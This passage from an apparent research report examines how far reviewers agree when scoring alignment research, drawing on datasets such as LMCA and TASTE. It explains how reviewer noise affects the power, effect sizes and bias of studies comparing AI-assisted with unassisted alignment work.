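Evaluators agreed far more about whether a paper's methods were sound than about whether it advanced knowledge. Alignment reviewers often have to judge whether a paper advances knowledge.

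The evaluators also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the paper's true percentile. For the overall score, one evaluator's best estimate fell inside the other's range only 64.5% of the time. This rate needn't reach 90%, since the range is for the true percentile and not the other evaluator's estimate, but it suggests that many evaluators were overconfident.

The overall alpha of 0.516 may come partly from differences between research areas. The two largest areas, global health and development economics, supply 21 of the 49 papers and had alphas of −0.014 and −0.279 respectively. A mixed group of five economics and welfare papers had an alpha of 0.877. Reinstein reports 0.216 for research on catastrophic risks and forecasting, the area nearest to alignment, but that is based on only four papers and could easily be far off. He calls the analysis preliminary and says he made it with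 an AI coding assistant. At least one of its written conclusions, about whether papers deserve better journals than they will get, contradicts its own statistical test, so the tables are a better guide than the text.

### From conference panels to scores for alignment work

The NeurIPS disagreement rates don't transfer directly to studies of alignment work because they describe accept-or-reject decisions, which several reviewers and an area chair make after discussion and a reply from the authors. A study of AI assistance typically collects a grade from each reviewer and has no cut-off. The reliability implied by the correlation between committees, about 0.26 for a single grader in 2021, is a better starting point than the 23% or 26% disagreement rates.

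Even 0.26 may be too high for a study that gives competent researchers the same question, because their write-ups will vary less in quality than submissions from a whole field. If a conference reviewer has a reliability of 0.3 and the variance in quality halves while reviewer noise stays the same, reliability falls to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.7) = 0.18.

An alignment study could get more careful reviews than NeurIPS, whose reviewers are unpaid and read several papers alongside their own work. A research team can pay for closer reading and give reviewers a rubric written for one question. It may have trouble finding reviewers, though, because the alignment field is much smaller than machine learning, and a small panel could come mostly from one school of thought. In its experiments, NeurIPS drew both committees at random from the same large pool, so the results measure how much the choice of reviewers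 matters within that pool but can't reveal a mistake the whole pool makes.

The 2021 experiment also has an encouraging result for comparisons of assisted and unassisted work, which depend on averages rather than the right verdict on each write-up. The two sets of committees disagreed about almost a quarter of the papers, yet one accepted 23.4% of them and the other 22.1%. Most of their disagreements cancelled out because neither set was consistently more generous. A general bias for or against recognisably AI-assisted write-ups would not cancel out.

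## How far alignment reviewers agree with one another

Three recent projects allow a rough comparison of alignment reviewers with those at NeurIPS and the NIH, because each had two or more people separately score the same material. Raters agreed well on short arguments in one project and on the reporting practices of published papers in another. In the third, which used research proposals, first-round agreement was near chance. Of the three kinds of material, proposals are the closest to what reviewers would score in a study of AI assistance.

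### Scoring arguments against a shared rubric

The arguments come from a dataset that Cooper and colleagues now call LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation). Their paper, dated September 2025 and released in July 2026, describes 951 critiques of 442 positions, with 1,458 ratings. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes the larger August 2026 release, which has 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings. The tests of rater agreement below use the earlier version.

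A position is any claim or argument, from a single line to a long essay. The largest group comes from books, and others come from blogs, magazines, philosophy coursework and language models. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. The team picked many of these because its best AI judges disagreed about them, so the dataset includes some deliberately hard cases. Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

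- Centrality: how badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
- Strength: how far the critique refutes those claims.
- Correctness: what share of the critique is true.
- Clarity: how well a reader who makes an effort can pin down its meaning.
- Dead weight: how much of it contributes nothing to the argument.
- Single issue: whether it sticks to one objection.
- Overall: how good the critique is, starting from centrality × strength and adjusting for insight, clarity, errors and padding.

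The first two dimensions, centrality and strength, are hard to separate. One rater gave a critique of approval voting 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, and another gave it 0.34 and 0.94. The products are nearly equal, at 0.34 and 0.32, and both raters gave an overall score of 0.35, so they had divided the same judgement differently between the two dimensions. Cooper and colleagues therefore compare raters on the product alone. Reporting agreement separately for each line of a rubric could make reviewers look less reliable than they are.

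Raters score each critique before they see anyone else's scores. Rating a short critique takes 5 to 15 minutes. When two raters differ widely, they discuss the case and either can add a revised rating, but the dataset keeps the original. Most critiques are never discussed this way because only one person has scored them. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the paper, and the next most active rater, Caspar Oesterheld, rated 211.

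### The rating test

To see how closely other people's scores would match, the team had several raters score a random subset of 52 critiques covering 19 positions. Four raters scored all 52, a fifth scored 43 and a sixth scored 23. They then discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, spending seven to eight hours in two meetings and more time in writing. They were instructed to change a score only for a reason related to the argument, never just because others disagreed.

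Cooper and colleagues measured how far each rater was from the average of everyone's final ratings:

distance = 0.5 × gap in overall score + 0.2 × gap in centrality × strength + 0.1 × gap in clarity + 0.1 × gap in correctness + 0.05 × gap in dead weight + 0.05 × gap in single issue

For very unclear critiques, only clarity and the overall score count. Each range below runs from the rater closest to the final average to the rater furthest from it. The last row gives the figure for GPT-5, the best AI judge at the time.

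| | The critiques that all six rated | Whole test set |
|---|---|---|
| First ratings | 0.064 to 0.149 | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Final ratings | 0.044 to 0.065 | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5 | 0.153 | 0.169 |

The final ratings are close together, but the method guarantees some of that agreement. Each rater's own scores are part of the average, and all the raters had spent hours persuading one another. In the NIH replication, discussion increased agreement within panels but not between them. The LMCA test had only one panel, so nobody knows whether a second group would have settled on the same scores.

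Scores from before any discussion are better evidence of independent agreement. Oesterheld's scores differed from Cooper's first scores by an average of 0.139 on the 209 critiques they both rated. Two other raters differed from Cooper's first scores by an average of 0.159 on 127 critiques and 0.151 on 103. On the same critiques, GPT-5 differed from Cooper by 0.20 to 0.21, clearly more than the human raters did, though not by a wide margin.

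Cooper also rechecked nearly all her own test ratings before she saw the other raters'. Her distance from the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077, most of the way to the 0.058 to 0.069 that the raters reached after discussion. She could see the AI judges' ratings while she did this, but the team thought they helped much less than the second look itself. She had also made many of her first ratings under earlier versions of the rubric, which put them at a disadvantage. Even so, a good part of the initial disagreement seems to have been slips and changes of mind that one careful person could fix alone.

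### What the raters disagreed about

When raters' initial scores differed widely, the most common reasons were that they had read the position or the critique differently, or disagreed about how much detail a critique needs to refute a position. Sometimes they disagreed about whether a line of argument was right. Large gaps in correctness scores were often trivial, because raters had guessed badly at what share of the statements were true.

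Discussion narrowed the vast majority of the large disagreements to 0.3 or less between any two raters. This is a loose standard for agreement, because the average overall score in the dataset is only a little above 0.3, so a gap of that size can separate an average critique from a worthless one. Cooper and colleagues say that in the middle of the strength scale, from about 0.2 to 0.8, they sometimes could not find a concrete reason for gaps smaller than 0.3.

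Three disagreements stayed large. In one, the raters read a text differently and went on finding each other's readings implausible.

Another disagreement was over a critique of the position that lack of money doesn't reduce anyone's freedom, because only active interference by other people can. The critique compares someone born without legs to someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and argues that both are equally unfree to walk. The four overall scores were 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78, depending on how intuitively compelling each rater found the example.

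The last was about housing quotas. The position is that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary, and the critique's objection is that people have a right to choose where they live. Overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, and the two raters at the extremes were 0.40 apart on the distance measure. The raters disagreed about how far the objection was "priced in", meaning that anyone who held the position would already know of the objection and accept the loss of choice.

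Readers of alignment work probably face the same problems more often. A research proposal leaves much of its reasoning unstated, so its reviewers have to decide what the author has already considered. Cooper and colleagues think that more context would have prevented many of their disagreements. In one encouraging case they report, raters held opposite views about whether a critique's conclusion was true but largely agreed on how strong the critique was.

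### What a ceiling of 0.85 implies

According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes benchmark results, a model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Cooper and colleagues expect the best possible ratings to score roughly 85, because the human ratings are noisy. They base this estimate on how far the experts agree with one another.

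To turn the ceiling into a reliability, suppose that a perfect judge would report each critique's true quality, and that the expert rating is true quality plus an error unrelated to it. The correlation between the two is then the square root of the reliability:

correlation = √(variance in quality / (variance in quality + variance in error)) = √reliability

If 0.85 is the correlation between expert ratings and true quality, the reliability of the ratings is 0.85² = 0.72. If it is instead the correlation between two equally noisy sets of expert ratings, the reliability is 0.85. The first reading fits the description of the ceiling better, but it assumes that the experts' errors are independent of quality and that the experts have no mistake in common. The calculation would count a shared mistake as quality.

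Even 0.72 is far above the reliability of a single conference reviewer, which is about 0.3. The dataset's ratings are partly the product of rechecking and discussion, which raises their reliability. So does the wide variation in the critiques' quality. Cooper and colleagues say that model-written critiques are disproportionately weak and that the long ones they wrote themselves are almost always strong. With half the variance in quality and equally noisy raters, reliability would fall from 0.72 to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.28) = 0.56.

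The raters are also unusual in that the four who scored the whole test set are now colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and two of them, Cooper and Oesterheld, produced most of the ratings. They developed the rubric together and have discussed many of the hard cases, so they may agree partly because they have come to think alike. Little of the material was about alignment, at least at first. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, which announced an early version, described AI safety and decision theory together as "only a small minority" of the items, though the team planned to add more.

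LMCA shows that a small, practised team can score short arguments fairly consistently. A panel of alignment researchers who had never worked together would probably score twenty-page papers less consistently.

### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, tests whether AI models can judge research ideas. To do this, the team first had to find out which ideas experienced researchers prefer. They started with 93 proposals that staff at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred the questions that might have motivated these proposals, and the team added some questions of its own. The model wrote 80 new proposals for each question. AI graders, with some human guidance, cut these to three per question, partly based on how closely each resembled one of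 the human proposals. This left 135 proposals, each under 300 words, for 45 questions.

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals, with four researchers on each question. They rated each proposal from 1 (a typical language-model idea) to 5 (the level of a full-time alignment researcher) and stated how confident they were. They had 90 minutes for five questions, or about six minutes per proposal. The four researchers on each question then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements, and each researcher revised their own scores. The pairs didn't talk to each other, so comparing a researcher's scores with the other pair's gives a fairer test of agreement than the final LMCA scores do.

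The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the other pair, leaving out ties:

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

The 53% agreement on all preferences before discussion is barely better than chance. The formula used for the NeurIPS co-authors' rankings, r = sin(π × (agreement − 0.5)), converts it to a correlation of about 0.09 between two researchers. Given sampling error alone, the true correlation could be anywhere from zero to about 0.25.

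Discussion didn't increase agreement between the two pairs overall. Agreement rose only for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence, where it reached 68%. That figure rests on about 60 comparisons, so the true rate could easily be 10 points higher or lower. The 68% matches the rate at which NeurIPS co-authors agreed about their own papers. Averaging two discussion partners' first-round scores gave 57% agreement, compared with 59% for one strongly confident researcher, so Baig and colleagues conclude that talking added something that pooling the scores did not.

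The low agreement reflects the proposals as much as the researchers. One model had written all the proposals, and several rounds of filtering had removed the worst, so they probably differed little in quality. Of the 1,071 overall scores, 72% were a 2 or a 3. Researchers also had instructions to expect many near-ties.

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Claude Fable 5 summarise and classify 129 disagreements by their main cause:

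| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answers the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

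The same model also helped devise the categories, so the shares are approximate. But the mix differs from LMCA, where most disagreements came from different readings of the text. Here, 44% came from differences in what researchers expect or value. Rereading can correct a misreading, but it won't settle whether novelty matters more than tractability. In one recorded discussion, a researcher preferred a proposal because it was a simple, foundational first step, while her partner disliked it for lacking novelty. They ended the discussion still disagreeing and left their rankings nearly unchanged.

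### What the 77% for expert humans measures

The finished benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals, and for each pair a model must pick the one an experienced researcher preferred. Fable 5, the best model, got 60% right, against an estimated 77% for expert humans. The 77% does not measure how accurately alignment researchers judge proposals.

The correct answer for each pair is the preference of one researcher, whom Baig and colleagues call the anchor. A pair qualified only if the anchor had strong confidence in both scores after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. No proposal could appear in more than 10 pairs. With 45 questions, three pairs per question and four researchers, there were about 540 judgements of two proposals for the same question, and only 19 met the first two conditions. Most of the benchmark (74 of the 92 pairs) therefore compares proposals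 for different questions.

Often no single researcher outside the anchor's discussion pair had scored both proposals in such a cross-question pair. Baig and colleagues simulated one by taking a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the anchor, and checking which score was higher. The 77% is how often this comparison agreed with the anchor across the 85 pairs where the scores weren't tied.

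The figure measures agreement with one other person on pairs where that person saw a clear difference, not whether either of them was right. Baig and colleagues think it slightly understates human agreement, because two researchers may use the 1–5 scale differently, and a gap in severity can reverse a comparison between their scores. But they justified their filters by showing that the filters raised agreement in the same data, which probably inflates the result a little.

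The answers also come mostly from three researchers, who supplied 79 of the 92. One of them supplied 38, and four other researchers supplied none. Four proposals appear 10 times each, and without them agreement falls to about 70%. The team had to drop pairs to enforce the limit of 10 appearances per proposal, and agreement ranged from 70% to 82% depending on which pairs were randomly dropped. Agreement was much lower in an extra round of data collection with 24 questions and four of the researchers, which the team left out of the benchmark.

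### Auditing how papers report their evidence

Agreement is much higher when reviewers check for specific practices. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a code of eight principles, such as full reporting of results, independent verification and an explicit account of uncertainty. A paper scores 0, 1 or 2 on each, for absent, partial or met. Navaie tried the rubric on eight influential alignment papers, and a second coder scored three of them. That gave 24 pairs of scores. The coders agreed on 83% of them, which is 20 out of 24, and weighted kappa was 0.79. (This version of kappa counts a one-step disagreement as a quarter as serious as a two-step one.)

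If the 24 scores were independent, 83% agreement would be compatible with a true rate of about 64% to 93%. But eight scores come from each paper, so they aren't independent and the uncertainty is greater. Navaie acknowledges that the coding was in-house and the sample wasn't random, and treats the result only as a sign that someone other than the author can use the rubric.

Another weakness of the kappa is that it pools the lines of the rubric and, as with the chatbot and the clinicians, a pooled figure can be high because of differences between groups. All eight papers scored 0 on full reporting and 0 on uncertainty accounting, and the averages for two more principles were identical in every group of papers. Two coders who had learned that alignment papers usually score 0 on one line and 1 on another would often agree without noticing any difference between papers.

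The rubric records observable practices, which Navaie notes "may track but do not equal research quality or safety impact". An author could use a language model to add a register of uncertainties and a statement of limitations, which would raise the score without improving the underlying idea.

### Assisted against unassisted work

Neither Cooper and colleagues, Baig and colleagues, nor Navaie report how far alignment researchers agree when several of them grade assisted and unassisted write-ups. The closest result is a side experiment by Baig and colleagues, in which researchers compared human-written proposals, paraphrased to about 500 words, with proposals from the team's system for prompting and filtering Opus 4.6. Each kind of proposal won about half the time. The researchers also agreed with one another only about half the time, so Baig and colleagues attributed the result mostly to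 noise.

You would expect an even split if the two kinds of proposal were equally good, but also if the reviewers couldn't tell good proposals from bad ones. A second comparison makes the latter more plausible. The same kind of contest between the elaborate system and plain Opus 4.6 also came out at about 50%, so the reviewers didn't detect any improvement the system made. They had no discussion stage and gave no confidence ratings, and the team concluded that they also needed more time. The prompts used to match the styles may also have favoured the AI side by limiting which ideas could fit.

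In December 2025, Baig and colleagues also entered two AI-generated proposals in the first selection round for the fellowship, and the selectors didn't know a model had written them. These were closer to AI-assisted work than the others, because people had picked them from a batch of 40 and made small edits. One ranked 37th out of 74 and the other ranked last, and nobody identified either as AI-written. Two proposals can't show much about AI assistance, and there are no figures on how far the selectors agreed.

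Anyone planning a proper comparison has to take a reliability estimate from elsewhere, and the choice matters a great deal because LMCA suggests about 0.72 and the first-round proposal scores suggest about 0.1. Write-ups on a shared research question are more like the proposals than like LMCA's mixture of strong and hopeless critiques. Their reliability could still be higher than the proposals', since human authors probably vary more than one filtered model does and paid reviewers could spend longer than six minutes on each write-up. Until someone runs a pilot with the intended reviewers and write-ups, a figure near the conference estimate of 0.3 is a more cautious guess than 0.72.

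## How reviewer noise weakens a measured difference between assisted and unassisted work

You can learn little from one reviewer's grade of one alignment write-up. A comparison of assisted and unassisted work averages over many write-ups, which cancels much of the noise. The remaining noise makes the measured difference in points less certain without pushing it up or down. Noise also shrinks the standardised difference, which is the measured difference divided by the standard deviation of the scores. But noise does not always make AI help look smaller than it is, and in results that reach statistical significance it can make it look much larger.

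### The difference in points

The invented study from the first section had a 10-point scale, a true assistance effect of 0.5 points, and variances of 1 for write-up quality, 0.5 for reviewer severity and 1.5 for remaining disagreement. Suppose it has 30 assisted and 30 unassisted write-ups, and the same reviewers score all 60. By the score equation, the group averages are:

- Assisted: overall mean + assistance effect + average quality + average severity + average disagreement
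- Unassisted: overall mean + average quality + average severity + average disagreement

Subtracting the unassisted group's average score from the assisted group's removes the overall mean. It also removes reviewer severity, because both groups have the same reviewers. The assistance effect remains, along with chance differences between the groups in quality and reviewer disagreement. These chance differences are as likely to favour one group as the other, so over many repeats of the study the measured difference would average 0.5 points, the size of the assistance effect, however noisy the reviewers were.

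Any single study will miss 0.5 by some amount. As before, averaging *k* reviewers divides the disagreement variance by *k*. Averaging over *n* write-ups then divides the sum of the quality and disagreement variances by *n*, and subtracting one group's average from the other's adds the two variances together:

standard error = √(2 × (quality variance + disagreement variance / *k*) / *n*)

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured difference and the true one. It is √(2 × 2.5 / 30) = 0.41 points with one reviewer per write-up and 0.32 with three. Reviewers who were always right would still leave 0.26, because one group may happen to contain better write-ups. Better reviewing reduces the error that comes from reviewers but not this sampling error. In an interview about measurement error, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2017) counted both poor instruments and the sampling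 variability that comes with small samples as noise.

### Power and the number of write-ups

The power of a study is the probability that it gives a statistically significant result when there is a real effect of a given size. By convention, a difference is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens 5% of the time when there is no effect. With one reviewer, that threshold is 1.96 × 0.41 = 0.80 points. Since the true effect is 0.5 points, the result is significant only when chance raises the measured difference at least 0.3 points above the true effect.

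| | One reviewer | Three reviewers | Perfect reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.40 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Standard error, 30 write-ups per group | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Power, 30 write-ups per group | 23% | 35% | 49% |
| Write-ups per group for 80% power | 157 | 94 | 63 |

Researchers commonly aim for a power of 80%. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, note that this requires a true effect 2.8 standard errors from zero. Solving the standard error formula for *n* gives:

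write-ups per group = 2 × 2.8² × (quality variance + disagreement variance / *k*) / effect²

The term in the inner brackets equals the quality variance divided by the reliability, so the number of write-ups needed is inversely proportional to reliability. A study with perfectly reliable reviewers needs 62.7 write-ups per group. At a reliability of 0.4, it needs 62.7 / 0.4 = 157. At 0.3, about what a conference reviewer achieves, it needs 209. At 0.1, roughly the first-round figure for Anthropic's research proposals, it needs 627, and few teams could collect that many on one research question.

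A stricter significance threshold raises the required sample size further. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for trials that randomly give some people access to AI, recommends a threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05 for novel claims. At that threshold, the study with 30 write-ups per group and one reviewer has a power of about 6%, and reaching 80% takes 266 write-ups per group. The guidelines also suggest a minimum intraclass correlation for graders, such as 0.70. Even with a correlation of 0.70, a study with 30 write-ups per group has a power of only 37% at the usual 0.05 threshold.

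### The standardised difference

Researchers standardise differences so that they can compare studies that use different scales, such as a 10-point grade and a percentile. *Caveats for using statistical significance tests in research assessments* (2011) explains that standardised measures have no scale because they depend on the variability in the data. In reviewer scores, some of that variability is disagreement between reviewers.

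When the same reviewers score everything, the variance of the scores within a group is the quality variance divided by the reliability, so their standard deviation is the true standard deviation of quality divided by √reliability. Dividing the assistance effect by this larger number gives:

measured standardised difference = true standardised difference × √reliability

In the invented study, the standard deviation of quality is 1, so the true standardised difference is 0.5. One reviewer's scores have a standard deviation of √2.5 = 1.58, which reduces the standardised difference to 0.5 / 1.58 = 0.32. Averaging three reviewers' scores gives 0.5 / 1.22 = 0.41. Statisticians call this effect attenuation. The same factor sets the ceiling on LMCA scores.

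Adding write-ups does not reduce attenuation. A study with 157 write-ups per group and one reviewer will estimate 0.32 more precisely, but 0.32 is still too low. A true standardised difference of 0.5 would appear as about 0.42 at LMCA's reliability of 0.72, 0.27 at 0.3 and 0.16 at 0.1, so two studies of the same AI system could seem to conflict when only their panels differ. Dividing the measured value by √reliability corrects the attenuation, provided the reliability estimate is good. The trial guidelines recommend reporting the effect in original units as well as in standardised form, which lets readers see whether a small standardised difference comes from a small effect or widely scattered scores.

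### Comparing safety work with capability work

Attenuation matters most when researchers compare AI's benefit to two kinds of work that they measure differently. Suppose that AI help raises the quality of both safety research and capability research by a true standardised difference of 0.5. Benchmarks and automated tests score the capability work with a reliability of 0.95, and one reviewer scores the safety work with a reliability of 0.4. The measured differences are:

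- Capability work: 0.5 × √0.95 = 0.49
- Safety work: 0.5 × √0.4 = 0.32

AI would seem to help capability work about 50% more than safety work, even though it helps both equally. Averaging three reviewers' scores narrows the gap to 0.49 for capability work and 0.41 for safety work, but doesn't close it. Attenuation can also make the larger benefit look smaller. If the true benefit to safety work were 0.75, 50% larger than the benefit to capability work, it would appear as 0.47.

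With 30 write-ups per group, the capability study also has more statistical power than the safety study, 47% compared with 23%. If researchers ran one of each, there would be a 36% chance that only the capability result was significant and a 12% chance that only the safety result was. Someone who read the abstracts of many such pairs would conclude that AI speeds up capability work and may do nothing for safety.

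Reporting the differences in points doesn't solve this, because a point on a reviewer's scale isn't equivalent to a point on a benchmark. There could also be a real gap in how much AI helps the two kinds of work, since Bowkis and colleagues expect automation to have particular trouble with the fuzzy tasks that are common in alignment. Without a reliability figure for each kind of work, we can't tell a real gap from one produced by attenuation.

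### Different reviewers for each group

So far both groups have had the same reviewers. Suppose instead that three reviewers score the assisted write-ups and three others score the unassisted ones, perhaps because two teams collected the two sets at different times. Reviewer severity then no longer cancels out of the difference between the groups. The average severity of a three-person panel has a variance of 0.5 / 3 = 0.17, and the difference between two panels has a variance of 0.33, so severity alone contributes a standard error of √0.33 = 0.58 points.

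Adding the earlier noise gives a standard error of √(0.10 + 0.33) = 0.66 with 30 write-ups per group. The standard error is still 0.59 with 157 per group and 0.58 with 1,000. More write-ups can't lower it further because each new one goes to the same harsh or lenient panel. This floor is larger than the true effect of 0.5 points. Even with unlimited write-ups and exact knowledge of how much reviewers vary in severity, power would be about 14%. Reaching 80% power would take 32 reviewers in each group.

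Survey statisticians and trial designers know this problem as clustering. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a paper on AI editing of program code, uses the standard formula for it. Its experiments run each task several times, and runs of the same task tend to resemble each other. The variance of an average therefore grows by a factor called the design effect:

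design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of observations in a cluster and ρ is the intraclass correlation between them. In the invented study, a cluster is the set of write-ups that one panel scores. Panel severity accounts for 0.17 of a total variance of 1.67, so ρ is 0.1. For 30 write-ups the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9, so they carry as much information as 30 / 3.9 = 7.7 independent ones. However many write-ups the panel scores, they never carry more information than 1 / 0.1 = 10 independent ones. The same reasoning applies to several write-ups by one author, since a good researcher will probably produce more than one good write-up.

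Random assignment avoids the floor. If each write-up goes to three reviewers drawn at random from a large pool, both groups get some harsh reviewers, and differences in severity raise the standard error only from 0.32 to 0.33.

### A null result read as "no benefit"

In the invented study with one reviewer, 77% of attempts would find no significant difference even though AI help raises scores by half a point. Missing a real effect is a Type II error. A typical nonsignificant result might be a difference of 0.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 1.1. That interval includes both a half-point harm and a one-point benefit, so the result is little evidence that AI help has no effect.

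The code-editing paper reports the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true effect that the design would detect with 80% power. It rejects calculating power from the observed effect, as some researchers do after a null result, on the grounds that this adds nothing to the p-value. The minimum detectable effect is about 2.8 times the standard error, or slightly more in small samples. For the invented study it is 1.14 points with one reviewer, 0.89 with three and 0.72 with perfect reviewers. A null result with one reviewer therefore doesn't count against a benefit of 0.5 points, because the study could reliably detect only benefits of 1.14 points or more.

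Showing that AI help makes little difference requires an equivalence test, which the trial guidelines suggest considering when researchers expect a small or null effect. It tests whether the difference lies within a margin fixed in advance, rather than whether it is zero. If the margin is half a point either way and AI help truly has no effect, 80% power requires about 171 write-ups per group with one reviewer and 103 with three. Both numbers are slightly higher than those needed to detect a half-point benefit.

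### A significant result that exaggerates

When a noisy study does reach significance, its estimate is usually too large. With one reviewer, only a difference of at least 0.80 points counts as significant, which is 1.6 times the true effect. Gelman and Carlin define the exaggeration ratio as the average size of the significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect. Applying their definition to the invented study gives:

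| | One reviewer | Three reviewers | Perfect reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest significant difference | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Average significant difference | 1.04 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Exaggeration ratio | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

For unbiased, normally distributed estimates, Gelman and Carlin find that statistically significant results substantially exaggerate the true effect when power falls below 50%. At 80% power, the average exaggeration is only 12%. Below about 10% power, significant results also often have the wrong sign. Their main example is a claim that attractive parents have more daughters, based on a difference of 8 percentage points in a survey of 2,972 people. Other research suggests that the true difference is at most about 1 point. If it were 1 point, a significant result from that survey would be about eight times too large on average, with a 19% chance of having the wrong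 sign.

Exaggerated effects also occur in medical trials. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (van Zwet, Schwab and Senn, 2020) analysed 23,747 trial results from the Cochrane database of medical reviews. It estimated that the median power was 0.13, and that a result just significant at the 5% level overstates the true effect by a factor of 1.7. If the true effect were as large as half a standard deviation, an alignment study with 30 write-ups per group and one reviewer would have more power than the median medical trial.

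Statisticians disagree about how measurement error affects estimated effect sizes. In *Measurement error and the replication crisis* (2017), Loken and Gelman argued that it does not always reduce them, and warned against treating a result as stronger because it was found despite noisy measurement. Schimmack and Carlsson, in *Random Measurement Error Reduces Power, Replicability, and Observed Effect Sizes*, accept the warning but emphasize power, because any study with less than 50% power must overestimate the effect to reach significance. Replication Index's *Loken and Gelman are still wrong* (2023) goes further, reporting simulations in which a constant amount of random error shrinks the estimates.

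In the invented study, whether reviewer noise worsens the exaggeration among significant results depends on the units. The average difference in points rises from 0.71 with perfect reviewers to 1.04 with one reviewer. The average standardised difference falls slightly, from 0.71 to 0.66, because attenuation counteracts the effect of selecting for significance. Both one-reviewer averages are above the true 0.5, and 0.66 is twice what the same study would report on average if researchers published every result. Correcting the 0.66 for attenuation would give 1.04, which is further from the truth. The correction is suitable only for estimates that were not selected for significance.

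Calculating the exaggeration ratio also requires a guess at the true effect, which has to come from outside the study. Lakens (2025) was surprised that Gelman said he would not use these calculations in practice and that their value was rhetorical, because the 2014 paper had firmly recommended them. They are more useful for planning a study, or deciding how sceptical to be of one, than for improving a published estimate.

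### Whether noise only makes a study conservative

Reviewer noise reliably works against finding a benefit only if the errors have the same average for assisted and unassisted work. Even then, noise tends to exaggerate the differences that reach statistical significance. Researchers often overlook these problems when they defend a noisy measure by saying that any benefit they find must be real and is probably larger than it looks.

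*Transportability of Outcome Measurement Error Correction* (2019), a paper on trials with mismeasured outcomes, allows for the alternative by giving each group its own error, with its own mean and variance. The average measured difference is then:

measured difference = true difference + average error on assisted work − average error on unassisted work

The last two terms cancel if both groups have the same reviewers and those reviewers can't tell which work is assisted, but they may not cancel if reviewers can tell. Suppose that alignment reviewers guessed correctly 80% of the time, about as often as the clinicians in the diabetes study, and took 0.6 points off anything they believed was AI-assisted. Assisted write-ups would lose 0.48 points on average and unassisted ones 0.12, so a true benefit of 0.5 would appear as 0.14. If the reviewers were impressed by AI prose and added 0.6 points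 instead, the measured benefit would be 0.86, and a tool that did nothing would appear to help by 0.36 points. Collecting more write-ups would narrow the confidence interval without removing this bias. The 80% figure may be too high, because work by people with AI help is probably harder to recognise than a chatbot's answers.

Differences in severity can also create an apparent benefit where none exists. When separate panels score the two groups, researchers who overlook these differences will calculate the standard error from the scatter of scores within each group. In the invented study with three reviewers per group, they would get 0.32, when the true value is 0.66. If AI help had no effect, they would still find a significant difference in 35% of studies, instead of the intended 5%. With 157 write-ups per group, the false alarm rate is 65%, because the calculated standard error keeps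 falling while the true one barely changes. According to the trial guidelines, inconsistent grading can reduce power and also introduce a bias that varies with the experimental condition.

The defence can fail in a third way, even when errors have nothing to do with who got AI help. *Robust Designs for Prospective Randomized Trials Surveying Sensitive Topics* (2021), a paper on trials in which some people misreport their answers, shows that more misreporting is certain to reduce the power to detect an effect only if the size of the effect is unrelated to who misreports. An alignment study could violate this condition. Suppose AI help adds 1 point to write-ups on easy questions and takes 0.5 off write-ups on hard ones, with equal numbers of each, so that the true average benefit is 0.25. If reviewers can't judge answers to the hard questions and give them all a 5, the measured benefit is 0.5,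 twice the true benefit.

Whether noise is conservative also depends on what the researchers hope to find. Noisy reviewers make a small standardised difference or a null result more likely. That makes it harder to show that AI improves alignment research, but it helps a company that wants to show that its assisted safety work is no worse than unassisted work.

### What people who run uplift trials report

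Trials that compare people with and without access to AI, often called uplift trials, are the existing studies most similar to a study of assisted alignment work. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who had run such trials or were running them in July and August 2025. The 16 trials they discussed ranged from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. Most were in areas where outcomes can be fairly concrete, such as biology, software engineering and cybersecurity.

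A median-sized uplift trial would have about 55 people in each group. If each person produced one write-up and the variances matched those in the invented study, the trial's power to detect a benefit of half a standard deviation would be 38% with one reviewer, 57% with three and 75% with perfect reviewers. A typical trial is therefore too small to detect such a benefit reliably, even with perfect scoring.

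Yet the interviewees did not complain much about noise. Paskov and colleagues sorted the reported problems by the kind of validity they threaten, and left out the category for statistical problems because the reported problems concerned defining, identifying and generalising an effect rather than estimating it. The interviewees worried about whether tasks resembled the real world, whether the control group was secretly using AI, and whether the model had changed partway through the trial. This is weak evidence that noisy outcomes don't matter, because the interviewers asked people to concentrate on difficulties specific to AI, and statistical noise affects trials of all kinds. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company.

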